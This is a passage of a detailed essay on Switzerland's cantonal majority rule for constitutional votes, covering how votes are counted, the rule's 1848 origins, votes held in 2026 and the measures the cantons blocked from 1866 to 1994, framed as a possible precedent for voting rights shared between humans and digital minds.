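# The Swiss cantonal majority: when cantons overrule the voters, and what such a veto would mean between humans and digital minds

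## How a Swiss constitutional vote is decided

The cantonal majority (*Ständemehr* in German) is one of the two majorities that an amendment to the Swiss federal constitution must win. Switzerland is a federation of 26 cantons, member states with their own constitutions, parliaments and taxes, and its citizens vote on national questions up to four times a year. For most laws, only the national total matters. For constitutional amendments, officials count the same ballots twice, once nationally and once by canton. Ten times since the federal state was founded in 1848, a majority of voters has approved a proposal and the cantons have blocked it. The latest case was the responsible business initiative of 2020, which would have made Swiss companies liable in Swiss courts for certain harms abroad.

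The rule lets a minority of voters block what the majority wants, if they live in the right cantons. It is therefore a precedent for a problem that no state has yet faced, which is how human voters could keep a say if they shared a political system with a far larger number of digital minds. Digital minds here are artificial systems assumed, for the argument, to have interests that count morally and a claim to vote. The details of how the rule works largely determine how good a precedent it is.

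### Three kinds of vote, two kinds of majority

The Swiss distinguish three kinds of federal vote, according to who sets them in motion.

A mandatory referendum takes place without anyone requesting it. Article 140 of the *Federal Constitution of 18 April 1999 of the Swiss Confederation* (English text, droit-bilingue.ch, 1999) requires one for constitutional amendments, accession to organisations for collective security (such as NATO) or to supranational communities (such as the EU), and emergency federal acts that lack a constitutional basis and stay in force for more than a year. Each needs the approval of "the People and the Cantons", which means a double majority made up of a popular majority (more than half of the valid votes cast nationwide) and a cantonal majority (more than half of the 23 cantonal votes). Under Article 195, a partial or total revision of the constitution takes effect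 only once both the people and the cantons have accepted it. Lawyers disagree over whether the list in Article 140 is complete, which matters most for treaties with the EU.

An optional referendum is a vote on an ordinary law or on certain treaties, held only on request. According to easyvote, a Swiss service that explains votes to young people, 50,000 voters or eight cantons must demand the vote within 100 days of the law's publication. Otherwise, the law takes effect without a vote. If a vote is held, the popular majority alone decides.

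Citizens can also propose a constitutional amendment through a popular initiative. Under Article 139, they must collect 100,000 signatures within 18 months. Most initiatives are submitted as a finished text. According to a fact sheet by the Swiss Parliament, such a text always goes to a vote and needs the consent of both the people and the cantons. Initiators may instead submit a general request and leave the drafting to parliament, but the resulting draft needs the same double majority.

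Legally, the vote on an initiative is a mandatory referendum too, and the Swiss Federal Chancellery, the government's central administrative office, classifies it that way. The legal rank of the text determines the required majority. Swiss citizens have no federal initiative for ordinary laws, so a group outside parliament that wants to create something new must write it into the constitution and win a majority of the cantons as well as the voters. Stopping a law takes only a majority of the voters.

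The people alone decide a few preliminary questions about the constitution, such as whether to begin a total revision when an initiative demands one (Article 140 in droit-bilingue.ch's edition). The finished text still needs a majority of both voters and cantons. According to Swissinfo, the international service of the Swiss public broadcaster, no vote can be won with a majority of cantons alone.

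### The count, step by step

Article 142 sets out how the votes are counted, and a recent vote shows how this works. On 14 June 2026 the Swiss voted on the initiative "No Switzerland of 10 million", from the national-conservative Swiss People's Party (SVP). According to SRF, the German-language public broadcaster, the initiative would have required Switzerland to keep its permanent resident population below ten million until 2050. If the population had passed that limit, the country would have had to terminate treaties that add to population growth, including, after two years, the free movement of persons with the EU.

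The first step is the national total, which excludes blank and invalid ballots. In June there were 34,734 of these. The valid ballots were 1,492,857 yes and 1,809,246 no, a yes share of 45.2%.

Officials then look at each canton separately. A canton's vote is the result among its own voters, and its government and parliament have no part in it. The Canton of Uri's *Abstimmung Bund vom 14. Juni 2026* (2026) records 59.90% in favour in that small mountain canton, so Uri's vote was a yes. Municipalities do not count as units within a canton the way cantons do within the country, so a canton can vote no even if most of its municipalities vote yes. The Canton of Zug's *Volksinitiative «Keine 10-Millionen-Schweiz! (Nachhaltigkeitsinitiative)»* (2026) shows the initiative ahead in six of the canton's eleven municipalities and behind in the other five. Those five include the city of Zug and the large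 suburbs, and 52.36% of voters across the canton voted no, so Zug's vote was a no.

The size of a canton's majority makes no difference either. In Geneva 65% of voters rejected the initiative, according to World Radio Switzerland's *voters reject 10m but accept tougher military rules*, and this counted as one cantonal no, the same as Zug's narrow rejection. Geneva's no votes beyond 50% counted only toward the national total.

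Twenty cantons have one vote each, and Obwalden, Nidwalden, Basel-Stadt, Basel-Landschaft, Appenzell Ausserrhoden and Appenzell Innerrhoden have half a vote each, which makes 23 in all. The half votes reflect history rather than size. Each pair descends from an older canton that divided (Appenzell in 1597, Basel in 1833, Unterwalden in the Middle Ages) and has shared one vote ever since. The Canton of Basel-Landschaft's *Volksinitiative «Keine 10-Millionen-Schweiz! (Nachhaltigkeitsinitiative)»* (2026) lists 192,865 people entitled to vote, who share half a cantonal vote. Zug has 80,118, who share a whole one, so a voter in Zug has nearly five times the weight of a voter in Basel-Landschaft.

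A proposal needs more than half of the 23 cantonal votes. Since these votes come in steps of one half, the smallest majority is 12. An 11.5 to 11.5 tie is possible if an odd number of the half-vote cantons is on each side. A tie defeats the proposal, because droit-bilingue.ch's text of Article 142 requires that "a majority of the Cantons approve". Opponents therefore need only 11.5 cantonal votes to block it.

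The requirement also lets a popular majority block a proposal that most cantons support. In 2002 an SVP initiative against abuse of the asylum system won 12.5 of the 23 cantonal votes but failed because 50.1% of voters rejected it.

The popular and cantonal results are combined in only one case. When parliament sets a counter-proposal against an initiative, voters may approve both and say in a tie-break question which one they prefer if both pass. Under Article 139b, if the voters prefer one text and the cantons the other, officials add each text's percentage of the popular vote to its percentage of the cantonal votes, and the text with the higher sum wins. On 8 March 2026 voters answered such a question about two texts on the protection of cash, but their answers had no effect because only the counter-proposal passed.

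### The compromise of 1848

Counting votes by canton is older than the federal state. Before 1848 the cantons were nearly sovereign, and their common body was the Diet (*Tagsatzung*), where envoys voted as their cantons instructed. Each of the 22 cantons had one vote, so small Uri counted as much as Zurich or Bern, and the two halves of a divided canton shared one vote.

In 1845 seven Catholic and conservative cantons (Lucerne, Uri, Schwyz, Unterwalden, Zug, Fribourg and Valais) formed a defensive league, the Sonderbund. They feared the liberal cantons, which wanted a stronger central state and had more people. In July 1847 the Diet ordered the league to dissolve. The seven cantons refused, and in November the Diet's army defeated them in under four weeks.

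The winners wrote the constitution. Some of the radicals among them would have liked to base the new state on the national majority alone, but they settled for a compromise. Parliament would have two chambers, a National Council with seats by population and a Council of States with two members for each canton and one for each half-canton. Amendments followed the same idea and would need a majority of the voters and a majority of the cantons. A summary by the Swiss Parliament lists the mandatory constitutional referendum among the constitution's features.

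The cantons voted on the draft constitution in the summer of 1848. By the usual count, 15½ accepted it and 6½ rejected it, including five of the seven defeated cantons. The Diet put it into force in September anyway, so the small Catholic cantons had no veto over joining the new state. They did gain a weight in every later change to the constitution, but they could block a change only together with other cantons, since seven were never enough.

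This bargain did not cover ordinary laws. The revised constitution of 1874 introduced the referendum on laws and left the decision to the popular majority, while the cantons kept their influence through the Council of States. The initiative for single amendments followed in 1891 and required a double majority from the start. The same division between laws and constitutional amendments applies today.

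### Why the number of votes is hard to change

If a parliamentary majority could split friendly cantons or merge hostile ones, it could create any cantonal majority it liked. Two articles of the Swiss constitution prevent this. Article 1 of the *Federal Constitution of the Swiss Confederation* (Swiss Parliament, 2024) names every canton in the federation, from Zurich to Jura, so adding or removing one requires amending the text. Article 53 requires any change in the number of cantons to have the consent of the cantons concerned and their citizens, as well as the consent of the People and the Cantons.

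The number of cantonal votes has changed once, when Jura became a canton. The Jura, a French-speaking and largely Catholic region in the north-west, had belonged to German-speaking and Protestant Bern since 1815, and separatists there campaigned for decades for their own canton. Local votes in the 1970s settled which districts would leave Bern. On 24 September 1978, 82.3% of voters and every canton approved the new canton in a national vote. It came into being on 1 January 1979, raising the number of cantonal votes from 22 to 23.

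Before 1979 a proposal needed 11.5 of the 22 cantonal votes, and since then it has needed 12 of 23. Bern kept its full vote despite losing territory, and the people of the new canton, previously a minority among Bern's voters, gained one of their own. Every existing canton gave up a little weight, and voters in each had approved the change.

Moving a border is easier because it does not change the number of votes. In 1996, the transfer of a single village, Vellerat, from Bern to Jura still went to a national vote. Under the present constitution, the federal parliament's approval is enough once the cantons and voters concerned have agreed, and the town of Moutier changed cantons this way at the start of 2026. Article 142 sets the half votes, so giving Basel-Landschaft a full vote, or Uri a smaller one, would require the double majority, and therefore the consent of cantons that would lose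 by the change.

### Two votes of 2026

Much confusion about the cantonal majority comes from mixing up votes that require it with votes that do not, and votes it decides with votes in which the cantons and the people agree. There was a good example of each in 2026.

On 8 March 2026 the Swiss voted in an optional referendum on a federal law that ends joint taxation of married couples. Spouses will file separate returns by 2032 at the latest. SRF's *Abstimmung 8. März 2026* (2026) reported that ten cantons had forced the vote, two more than the constitution requires, arguing that the law overturned their tax systems. About 1.66 million voters said yes and 1.40 million said no, a yes share of 54.3%.

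cash.ch's *Rund 54 Prozent Ja-Stimmen zum Wechsel zur Individualbesteuerung* reports strong support in French-speaking Switzerland, close to 69% in Vaud and 68% in Geneva, and majorities in more urban German-speaking cantons such as Zurich and Bern. Rural German-speaking Switzerland rejected the law, as did Valais and Ticino. In Appenzell Innerrhoden, nearly 68% voted no. The cantonal votes would have been 10 to 13 against, and cash.ch concluded that a cantonal majority requirement would have defeated the law. Press reports of "thirteen cantons" mean thirteen cantonal votes. Fifteen cantons rejected the law, but four of them have only half a vote each.

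None of this had any legal effect. SRF's results page, *Die Abstimmungsresultate vom 8. März 2026* (2026), lists cantonal votes for that Sunday's constitutional proposals but not for the tax law. The cantons could demand a vote on the law, but cantonal majorities did not count in deciding it. In Aargau, where 51% had voted no, Herzog (2026), in *Individualbesteuerung*, reminded local readers that the majority decides in a democracy, and that for once this applied to Aargau too.

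The same reform could easily have needed a majority of the cantons. Parliament had passed the law as an alternative to a popular initiative with the same aim, launched by the women's section of the Liberals (FDP). As easyvote explained before the vote, the initiators had withdrawn their text on condition that the law passed; had it failed, the initiative might have come to a vote instead. The initiative would have amended the constitution, and on the March figures it would have been an eleventh cantonal defeat. The 54.3% that passed the law would probably not have been enough to pass the amendment, although parties campaign differently when they know that small cantons count.

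The opponents then tried to change the constitution themselves. An initiative of the Centre party, which wanted to keep joint tax returns for couples but remove their disadvantages, came to a vote on 29 November. It won neither the popular nor the cantonal majority. According to cash.ch, 58.9% voted no, and only three cantons, Appenzell Innerrhoden, Schaffhausen and Uri, voted yes.

| Vote in 2026 | Legal form | Majority needed | Yes share | Cantonal votes, yes to no | Result |
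|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxation, 8 March | Law | Popular | 54.3% | 10 to 13 (no legal effect) | Accepted |
| Counter-proposal on cash, 8 March | Amendment by parliament | Double | 73.4% | 23 to 0 | Accepted |
| Cash initiative, 8 March | Popular initiative | Double | 45.6% | 9 to 14 | Rejected |
| "No Switzerland of 10 million", 14 June | Popular initiative | Double | 45.2% | 10 to 13 | Rejected |
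| Couples' tax initiative, 29 November | Popular initiative | Double | 41.1% | 2.5 to 20.5 | Rejected |

The population initiative of 14 June split the cantons 10 to 13, as the tax law had, but this time the cantonal votes had legal force. That afternoon SRF announced that the initiative had failed on the cantonal majority. This was correct but easy to misread, because the popular result was not yet final. Cantons publish their results one after another, and once the cantonal no votes add up to 11.5, the proposal can no longer pass. The initiative reached that point when Geneva reported. The popular majority takes longer to settle, because there is only a projection until the large cantons finish counting. World Radio Switzerland also noted that the initiative was out of reach before many cantons had declared.

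Voters rejected the initiative by 54.8% to 45.2%, as Jones (2026) reported in *Swiss voters reject population cap proposal*. Lavanchy (2026), in *Analysis of the Swiss vote against capping the population at 10 million*, put turnout at 58.9%, well above the recent average of 48.5%. Marcel Dettling, the SVP's president, complained to SRF that the cities had wiped out the countryside. But his party also lost the cantonal count, which favours small rural cantons.

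There have been ten cantonal defeats, meaning proposals that won the popular majority but missed the cantonal majority. The June initiative missed both, so it does not count as one, despite what the first headlines suggested. The initiative to cut the public broadcasting fee does not count either. SRF's *Abstimmungen und Wahlen live* (2026) reported in March that it had failed on the cantonal majority, but it had also lost the popular vote, with 38.1% in favour, and had won no cantons.

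## Six measures the cantons stopped between 1866 and 1983

The Swiss first voted on changes to their 1848 constitution in January 1866, and the cantons stopped one of them. They stopped five more measures by 1983. Parliament and the Federal Council (*Bundesrat* in German), the seven-member national government, had put forward five of the six, and trade unions had put forward the other. All six would have widened the federation's powers or freed it from limits on them. The first five defeats came before Jura became a canton, when there were 22 cantonal votes.

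| Date | Measure | Proposed by | Yes share | Cantonal votes, yes to no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January 1866 | Weights and measures | Government and parliament | 50.4% | 9.5 to 12.5 |
| 13 March 1955 | Protection of tenants and consumers | Trade unions | 50.2% | 7 to 15 |
| 15 November 1970 | Federal finance order | Government and parliament | 55.4% | 9 to 13 |
| 4 March 1973 | Education article | Government and parliament | 52.8% | 10.5 to 11.5 |
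| 2 March 1975 | Economic policy article | Government and parliament | 52.8% | 11 to 11 |
| 27 February 1983 | Energy article | Government and parliament | 50.9% | 11 to 12 |

### Weights and measures, 1866

The constitution of 1848 required the federation to unify weights and measures on the basis of a concordat, an agreement between cantons that nearly half of them had already joined. The concordat mixed metric units with feet and pounds. A federal law of 1851 made this mixture the national standard and gave the other cantons five years to adapt. Some cantons and many experts had asked for the pure metric system in 1848, because it was simpler and they expected international trade to adopt it (Bolliger 2010, *Wegen des Ständemehrs*).

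In 1866 the government and parliament put nine amendments to the vote on a single day. One would have deleted the reference to the concordat, leaving only the statement that fixing weights and measures was a federal matter. This would have allowed parliament to introduce the metre and the kilogram by ordinary law.

Opponents called unification expensive, useless and contrary to the will of the cantons, which had put effort into developing and regulating their own units. The government admitted that most cantons thought the change premature. The *Luzerner Zeitung*, a Catholic conservative newspaper, declared that people wanted to drink a *Schoppen* (a traditional measure) and not half a litre. But few newspapers discussed the metre at length, and most of the argument was about whether to revise the constitution at all.

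The Federal Chancellery's record, *Poids et mesures*, gives 159,182 yes and 156,396 no, a lead of 2,786 votes. The yes share was 91.4% in Zurich and 1% in Appenzell Innerrhoden. Of the seven Sonderbund cantons, only Fribourg and the Obwalden half of Unterwalden voted yes. The rest supplied 5½ of the 12½ cantonal no votes. Valais was the only canton with a French-speaking majority to vote no, by 7,050 to 6,554. Carlen's *Das Wallis und die Schweizerische Bundesverfassung von 1874* lists the amendment among those that Switzerland accepted and Valais did not, presumably because the national total was a yes.

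In 1866, eight cantons determined their cantonal vote by special procedures, according to Bolliger. Uri and Nidwalden called a special *Landsgemeinde*, an open-air assembly where citizens decide in person. Lucerne, Obwalden, Basel-Stadt and Schaffhausen polled those entitled to vote in cantonal affairs. In Fribourg and Ticino, the cantonal parliament cast the vote. So in these eight cantons, the people whose votes counted toward the national total were not always the people who decided the canton's position. Since the constitution of 1874, the result of the popular vote in each canton has counted as its cantonal vote.

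The 1874 constitution also made weights and measures a federal matter, in almost the same words that had failed eight years earlier. It passed by 340,199 to 198,013, with 14½ cantons in favour, though Valais rejected it by more than five to one. In 1875 Parliament passed a law making the metric system compulsory from the start of 1877. The cantons had accepted federal power over measures only as part of a new constitution, which they had to accept or reject as a whole.

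### Rents and prices, 1955

During the Second World War the government controlled prices and rents under emergency powers. In 1952 voters approved a temporary constitutional addition that kept weaker controls until the end of 1956. The Social Democrats and the unions had agreed to the addition, but the 1953 decree that put it into effect disappointed them because it relaxed rent control step by step and limited it to homes built before 1947.

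The Social Democrats considered a referendum against the decree. They dropped the idea when the Swiss Trade Union Federation decided to launch a popular initiative "for the protection of tenants and consumers", which looked like a better way to win concrete improvements. The unions collected signatures for five months and in February 1954 handed in 202,549 valid ones (Bundesrat 1954), about four times the number then required.

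The initiative would have let the federation supervise rents, goods and trade services until 1960, and set maximum prices where the market was seriously disturbed. Rents could not have risen above the level permitted at the end of 1953 without official approval, and the authorities could have relaxed rent control only if there were enough empty homes. Much of the text followed the government's own proposal for 1952, which parliament had weakened. The government now called the same approach too rigid, and parliament offered a counter-proposal that only extended the 1952 addition to 1960.

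All the centre-right parties, the main business associations and the homeowners' association opposed the initiative. They described it as a return to the war economy that would need a large bureaucracy, and argued that price rules do not work without rationing. In their view, rent limits would force owners into losses, which amounted to expropriation. They also objected that the text gave the government powers that belonged to parliament and the people.

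The initiative for more state control of prices and rents won 50.2% of the vote, on a turnout of 55.5%, but carried only six full cantons and two half-cantons. Bolliger (2010), in *Rückkehr zu mehr staatlicher Preis- und Mietzinskontrolle scheitert am Ständemehr*, finds a clear religious pattern. Ticino was the only canton with a large Catholic population to vote yes. Protestant Neuchâtel, Geneva and Vaud voted yes, but several mostly Protestant German-speaking cantons, among them Glarus, Thurgau and Schaffhausen, voted no. The Catholic cantons had no obvious religious stake in rent control, but many were rural and had fewer tenants, which may explain their votes as much as religion does.

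The counter-proposal also failed, with 40.7% of the vote, but it won 8½ cantonal votes to the initiative's 7. Until 1987, voters could not approve both an initiative and its counter-proposal, so people who wanted some form of price control had to choose one.

According to Swissvotes, the University of Bern's database of federal votes, the authorities read the two defeats as a wish to keep some state control of prices. Voters approved a further temporary extension in 1956 and another in May 1960, which loosened the controls again, as Bolliger (2010) describes in *Volk und Stände segnen eine Lockerung der Mietzins- und Preiskontrolle ab*. Tenant protection gained a lasting place in the constitution only on 5 March 1972, through an uncontroversial article that Graf (2010) describes in *Unbestrittener Mieterschutz* (undisputed tenant protection). The broad control of rents and prices that the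 unions had asked for in 1955, with strict conditions for lifting it, did not return.

### Tax rates, 1970

The finance order of 1970 won the largest popular majority that the cantons have overruled. It is also the only one of the ten measures the cantons have defeated in which the cantonal majority was part of what people voted on.

The federation was short of money. It had run surpluses until the mid-1960s, but its tasks were growing, and tariff cuts under the European Free Trade Association and the world trade agreement GATT were reducing its customs revenue. A speaker in the parliamentary debate, printed in *Finanzordnung des Bundes* (1970), recalled a deficit of 156 million francs for 1967 and planned deficits of 400 to 600 million a year for 1969 to 1971. An emergency programme meant to raise 300 to 400 million a year had already failed in the National Council.

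The government then proposed a fuller reform based on two taxes, the turnover tax on goods and the defence tax, which despite its name was a direct federal tax on income. Ending a 10% rebate on the turnover tax would have raised an extra 200 to 300 million francs a year. The reform would have lowered the income tax on incomes up to 87,500 francs and increased it above that, without collecting more from it in total. One aim was to undo bracket creep, which happens when inflation pushes people into higher tax bands although their real income has not grown. The cantons' share of the withholding tax, which the federation collects on interest and dividends, would have doubled from 6% to 12%.

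The main quarrel was over the constitutional limits on the two taxes. The constitution allowed the federation to levy them only until a fixed date, then the end of 1974, and set a ceiling for each rate. To exceed a ceiling or continue past the date, the government needed a constitutional amendment and therefore the double majority. The reform would have removed both the dates and the ceilings, so Parliament could have raised rates by ordinary law, subject at most to an optional referendum, which requires no cantonal majority. Bolliger (2010) notes in the subtitle of *Steuersätze* that this abolition of the cantonal majority failed for lack of a cantonal majority.

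The Council of States gave up the ceilings only after a fierce dispute. Resistance in the campaign came mainly from the right. The Liberal Democrats, a small party separate from the FDP, opposed the reform, as did the association of small businesses. All four governing parties recommended a yes, but they were divided. The leadership of the Conservative Christian-Social People's Party, a forerunner of today's Centre party, wanted to recommend a no, but the delegates overruled it by one vote. Prominent members of that party and of the FDP joined an action committee "for the rights of the people and cantons in tax matters". The committee launched an initiative that included all the reform's improvements but kept the time limit and the ceilings.

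Some on the left also opposed the reform, for different reasons. The communist Party of Labour and the Social Democrats of Geneva and Vaud complained that it relied too heavily on the turnover tax, which falls on everyone who buys goods, and taxed high incomes too lightly.

Supporters answered that the optional referendum was easy to launch and so protected the people's rights well enough. They also said that the cantons, which received federal subsidies, had an interest in healthy federal finances, and that the government needed flexible taxes to steer the economy. The reply about the referendum was correct for voters, but it did not answer the objection of the small cantons, whose extra weight would have disappeared from every later vote on tax rates.

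On 15 November 1970, 366,117 people voted for the reform and 294,965 against it (Bundesrat 1970). Eight full cantons and two half-vote cantons accepted it, while eleven full cantons and four half-vote cantons rejected it. The cantons of the old Sonderbund (Lucerne, Uri, Schwyz, Obwalden, Nidwalden, Zug, Fribourg and Valais) all voted no, as did St Gallen, Graubünden, Aargau, both Appenzells, Vaud and Geneva. Support ranged from 25.1% in Obwalden to 72.9% in Schaffhausen.

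The official figures also show that the popular majority came from Zurich and Bern. Yes led by 63,451 votes in Zurich and 26,748 in Bern, but by only 71,152 nationally. Outside these two cantons, 52.4% of voters rejected the reform. Turnout was high in Zurich, at 59.3% compared with 20.6% in Geneva, so the canton cast a quarter of all valid ballots with 17% of the electorate. But if turnout had been equal in every canton and each had split as it did, the yes share would still have been about 54%.

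The cantons rejected the reform 13 to 9, but some did so narrowly. Fribourg voted no by a margin of 522 votes and Vaud by 1,068. If 1,131 voters in Fribourg, Vaud and Appenzell Innerrhoden had voted yes instead of no, the reform would have passed with 11½ of the 22 cantonal votes.

The existing taxes still had four years to run, but Finance Minister Nello Celio presented a new proposal within a month of the vote. It kept the undisputed parts, including the higher turnover tax, the relief for lower incomes and the doubled share for the cantons, and it restored the time limit and the ceilings. It also raised the income tax rate from 9% to 9.5% as a concession to the left. Parliament extended the proposal's term from 1980 to 1982 and changed little else.

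On 6 June 1971, 72.7% of voters and every canton accepted the temporary compromise on federal revenue. In Vaud, which had narrowly voted no seven months earlier, 81.1% voted yes, the highest share in the country. Bolliger (2010), in *Deutliches Ja zur befristeten Einigungslösung bei den Bundeseinnahmen*, reports that supporters presented the compromise as an agreement between the opponents of the previous autumn. It was also the first federal vote open to women, who had won the right in February 1971.

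The second vote does not prove that the cantons had cared only about their veto, because the new version also had a higher income tax rate, which answered the left's complaint. But most of the money was the same in both versions, and the large change was the return of the limits that the right-wing committee had demanded. The cantons still have their veto on federal taxes. The constitution sets maximum rates and an expiry date for the direct federal tax and for value added tax, the successor to the turnover tax. In 2018 voters extended both taxes to the end of 2035.

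### Schools, 1973

The government next sought national rules on education. The constitutional article on schools had stood unchanged since 1902, and from the mid-1960s politicians increasingly wanted common standards across the cantons. The first draft, of 1971, made education a joint task of the federation and the cantons. Almost every organisation the government consulted agreed that a new article was necessary, but some cantons rejected any federal interference in primary schools, while other groups wanted federal powers at every level.

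The final text guaranteed a "right to education", which the government understood as a broad ban on discrimination. The cantons remained responsible for compulsory schooling but had to coordinate their systems. The federation could issue rules on that coordination, fix the length of compulsory schooling and set principles for secondary, higher and adult education. The National Council had added the power to issue coordination rules, which made the article more centralist than the government's version.

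Opponents attacked both of these points. They feared that federal coordination would take away citizens' say over local schools, and they argued that the state cannot guarantee education because it comes from lifelong personal effort. Left-wing groups replied that the opponents were defending their own privileges and wanted to keep poorer people out of higher education. Most parties supported the article, but few campaigned for it, and business and the unions spent less on it than on other votes.

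Only 27.5% of the electorate voted on the education article on 4 March 1973, the second-lowest turnout recorded until then. 52.8% voted yes, but Neuchâtel, Vaud, Valais, Aargau and most of the cantons in central and north-eastern Switzerland rejected the article. Menzi (2010), in *Das Bildungswesen bleibt eine Domäne der Kantone*, calls the result an accident, because 231 voters in Neuchâtel could have reversed it by voting yes instead of no.

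Observers at the time thought that French-speaking voters worried about their cultural integrity and about the school coordination their cantons had already achieved among themselves. In German-speaking Switzerland, they pointed to a strong attachment to cantonal autonomy and to doubts about the right to education. No survey seems to have been good enough to test either explanation, and Menzi says the cantonal results have no clear interpretation.

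On the same Sunday, voters accepted a separate article on federal support for scientific research. Commentators expected a modified education article to do well too, but that took 33 years. In 1997 a member of parliament proposed a new framework article. According to the Swiss Parliament's dossier, the proposal's aims were student mobility, compatibility with Europe and courses that fit together across the country. On 21 May 2006, 85.6% of voters and every canton accepted the resulting articles.

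Their solution differs from that of 1973 on the most contentious point, because it leaves schools to the cantons, which must harmonise matters such as the school starting age and the recognition of qualifications. The federation may legislate only where the cantons fail to agree. By then the cantons had also spent decades coordinating schools through their own treaties, so they were giving up much less.

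### Economic policy, 1975

The economic policy article (*Konjunkturartikel*) concerned the government's power to manage booms and recessions. When the Swiss economy overheated in the early 1970s, the constitution allowed federal intervention in economic crises but gave little basis for cooling a boom. The government therefore relied repeatedly on emergency law, for example to restrain construction and protect the currency in 1972. Both the government and critics of this practice wanted a proper constitutional basis.

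The government's 1973 draft let the federation, when the economy required it, depart from the freedom of trade and commerce, the constitutional guarantee that limits state interference in business. Parliament spent more than a year on the details. The Council of States insisted that the measures take account of the different regions. The National Council wanted to confine exceptional measures to money and credit, public finance and foreign trade, the three fields where intervention was already familiar.

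The compromise also allowed measures in other fields if they were necessary. In a boom, the federation could add temporary surcharges to direct and indirect taxes if it later paid the money back. According to Swissvotes, the National Council approved the final text by 133 to 16 and the Council of States by 24 to 3.

Support was weaker outside parliament. The four governing parties and every major business association except that of the small businesses recommended a yes, though without much enthusiasm. About half of the parties' cantonal branches recommended a no. The most determined opponents came from small business and from conservative circles close to the Ligue vaudoise, a strongly federalist movement in Vaud. They formed a committee "against permanent state intervention" and argued that the article would hand economic policy to technocrats and that, with a recession approaching, nobody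 needed a permanent article against overheating.

The Party of Labour opposed the article from the left and collected 87,595 signatures for its own initiative against inflation. The federalists also announced a rival initiative but never submitted it. It called for an economic policy that preserved "the rights of the people and cantons", which was nearly the slogan of the 1970 tax campaign.

On 2 March 1975 the article won 52.8% of the vote and exactly 11 of the 22 cantonal votes. The tie, the first among the cantons in the history of the federal state, defeated the article. All the cantons of western and central Switzerland except Neuchâtel and Uri voted no. So did most of the economically weaker cantons elsewhere, though not Graubünden, and some industrial ones such as Schaffhausen and Aargau. The blocking cantons were not exactly the same group as in 1970, when Uri and Graubünden had rejected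 the finance order and Schaffhausen had been its strongest supporter.

Menzi (2010) reports in *Ein Patt der Stände verhindert den Konjunkturartikel* that the result would have changed if 83 voters in Appenzell Innerrhoden had voted yes instead of no. The canton's half vote would then have switched sides, and the article would have passed by 11½ to 10½. Appenzell Innerrhoden was the country's smallest canton, with fewer than 4,000 eligible men in 1970. Supporters of the article doubted that so narrow a decision served federalism, while opponents welcomed it.

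Only 28.4% of the electorate voted, so about 14% was enough to defeat the article. A survey for Swiss television found that only 42% of these no voters knew what they had rejected, while 61% of yes voters understood the article's purpose. The supporters' committee had explained it in *Der neue Verfassungsartikel für die Stabilitätspolitik*, a brochure of more than 35 pages with statistics and a legal history, which probably reached few voters. Commentators blamed the political establishment for failing to explain a difficult subject, and a debate followed over whether direct democracy could cope with such questions. The survey makes it hard to read the cantonal no as a considered defence of federalism, at least among the voters who made the difference, though it does not show that better-informed voters would have decided otherwise.

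The government tried again within months because its opponents had accepted that some new rule was necessary, the defeat had been narrow and the economy remained unstable. It appointed an expert commission in the autumn of 1975 and sent parliament a second draft, the *Botschaft über einen Konjunkturartikel in der Bundesverfassung* (1976), on 27 September 1976.

The new article made concessions to each group of critics. For business, it limited departures from the freedom of trade to the three familiar fields, though the government could still use emergency law elsewhere. For the cantons, it dropped every provision that might affect their sovereignty, above all the federation's right to adjust subsidies and the cantons' share of federal revenue to the state of the economy. The federation's only new power was to require companies to build up tax-favoured reserves in good years to create jobs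 in bad ones. Parliament weakened even this by barring the federation from dictating how companies used the money.

On 26 February 1978, 68.4% of voters and all the cantons accepted the article. Support was lowest in Valais, at 52.7%. Only the Party of Labour and the federalist business associations of Vaud had recommended a no. *Entschärfter Konjunkturartikel findet eine Mehrheit* (Menzi 2010) reports that a survey after the vote again found most citizens badly informed about the content. The text and the position of the organised opponents had changed far more between the two votes than public knowledge had. When parties and associations agreed, a poorly informed electorate followed them in both small and large cantons.

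### Energy, 1983

The oil crisis of 1973 and the conflict over nuclear power put energy on the federal agenda. A government commission drew up an overall energy plan, and the government based its proposed constitutional article largely on it. The article would have let the federation set principles for the economical use of energy, regulate the energy consumption of vehicles, appliances and installations in buildings, and support new technologies. The government promised to respect the existing division of powers with the cantons and to rely on the market.

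Business opponents argued that new federal powers were unnecessary because people were already saving energy without them. Their committee pointed out in a brochure that total energy consumption had not grown since 1973 and that the Swiss used energy sparingly by international standards. Other opponents thought the article did too little. Environmentalists who disliked the government's text could instead hope for two more ambitious initiatives on energy and nuclear power, which were already awaiting a vote.

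On 27 February 1983, 50.9% of voters accepted the energy article, but it won only 11 of the 23 cantonal votes, one short of a majority. Turnout was 32.4%. Voters also accepted a new arrangement for fuel duties that day, by a narrow but larger margin. Menzi's *Stolperstein Ständemehr* (2010) attributes the energy article's defeat to German-speaking Switzerland. Valais, which is mostly French-speaking, also voted no, and Carlen counts this among the canton's many votes against limits on cantonal sovereignty.

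After the defeat, the Bundesrat told parliament that the federation lacked the constitutional basis for the balanced energy policy it had planned. In September 1984 voters rejected one of the pending initiatives, which demanded a much stricter energy-saving policy. It still won 45.8% of the vote, which *Achtungserfolg für die Umweltlobby* (Menzi 2010) treats as a respectable result for the environmental movement.

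The Chernobyl accident of 1986 changed the debate. On 23 September 1990, 71.1% of voters and every canton accepted an energy article with powers similar to the one the cantons had stopped in 1983. The same day, voters also approved a ten-year ban on new nuclear power stations, which went well beyond the 1983 article.

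## Culture, naturalisation and family policy: the defeats of 1994 and 2013

After blocking the energy article in 1983, the cantons did not overrule the voters again until 12 June 1994, when they blocked two amendments that had won a popular majority. One was on the promotion of culture, and the other would have eased naturalisation for young foreigners raised in Switzerland. A law to supply Swiss troops for peacekeeping drew most of the attention that day. It needed only a popular majority, and 57.2% of voters rejected it. The cantons next overruled the voters on 3 March 2013, when an article on family policy failed even though 54.3% of voters approved it.

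### Culture, 1994

The federation already supported culture, but the constitution did not expressly give it that task. A first attempt to change this failed in 1986. According to Swissvotes, a popular initiative would have reserved 1% of federal spending for culture, and a weaker counter-proposal would have let the federation support the cantons' efforts. As in 1955, voters could not approve both. The initiative won 16.7% of the vote and the counter-proposal 39.3%.

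Wernli, Sciarini and Barranco (1994) add the two shares together in *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmungen vom 12. Juni 1994* and find that only four cantons would have rejected a culture article. The sum probably overstates support, since some people who wanted a guaranteed 1% might have refused a text with no fixed amount. Even so, the combined vote gave the government reason to try again, and at the end of 1990 it opened consultations on a new draft.

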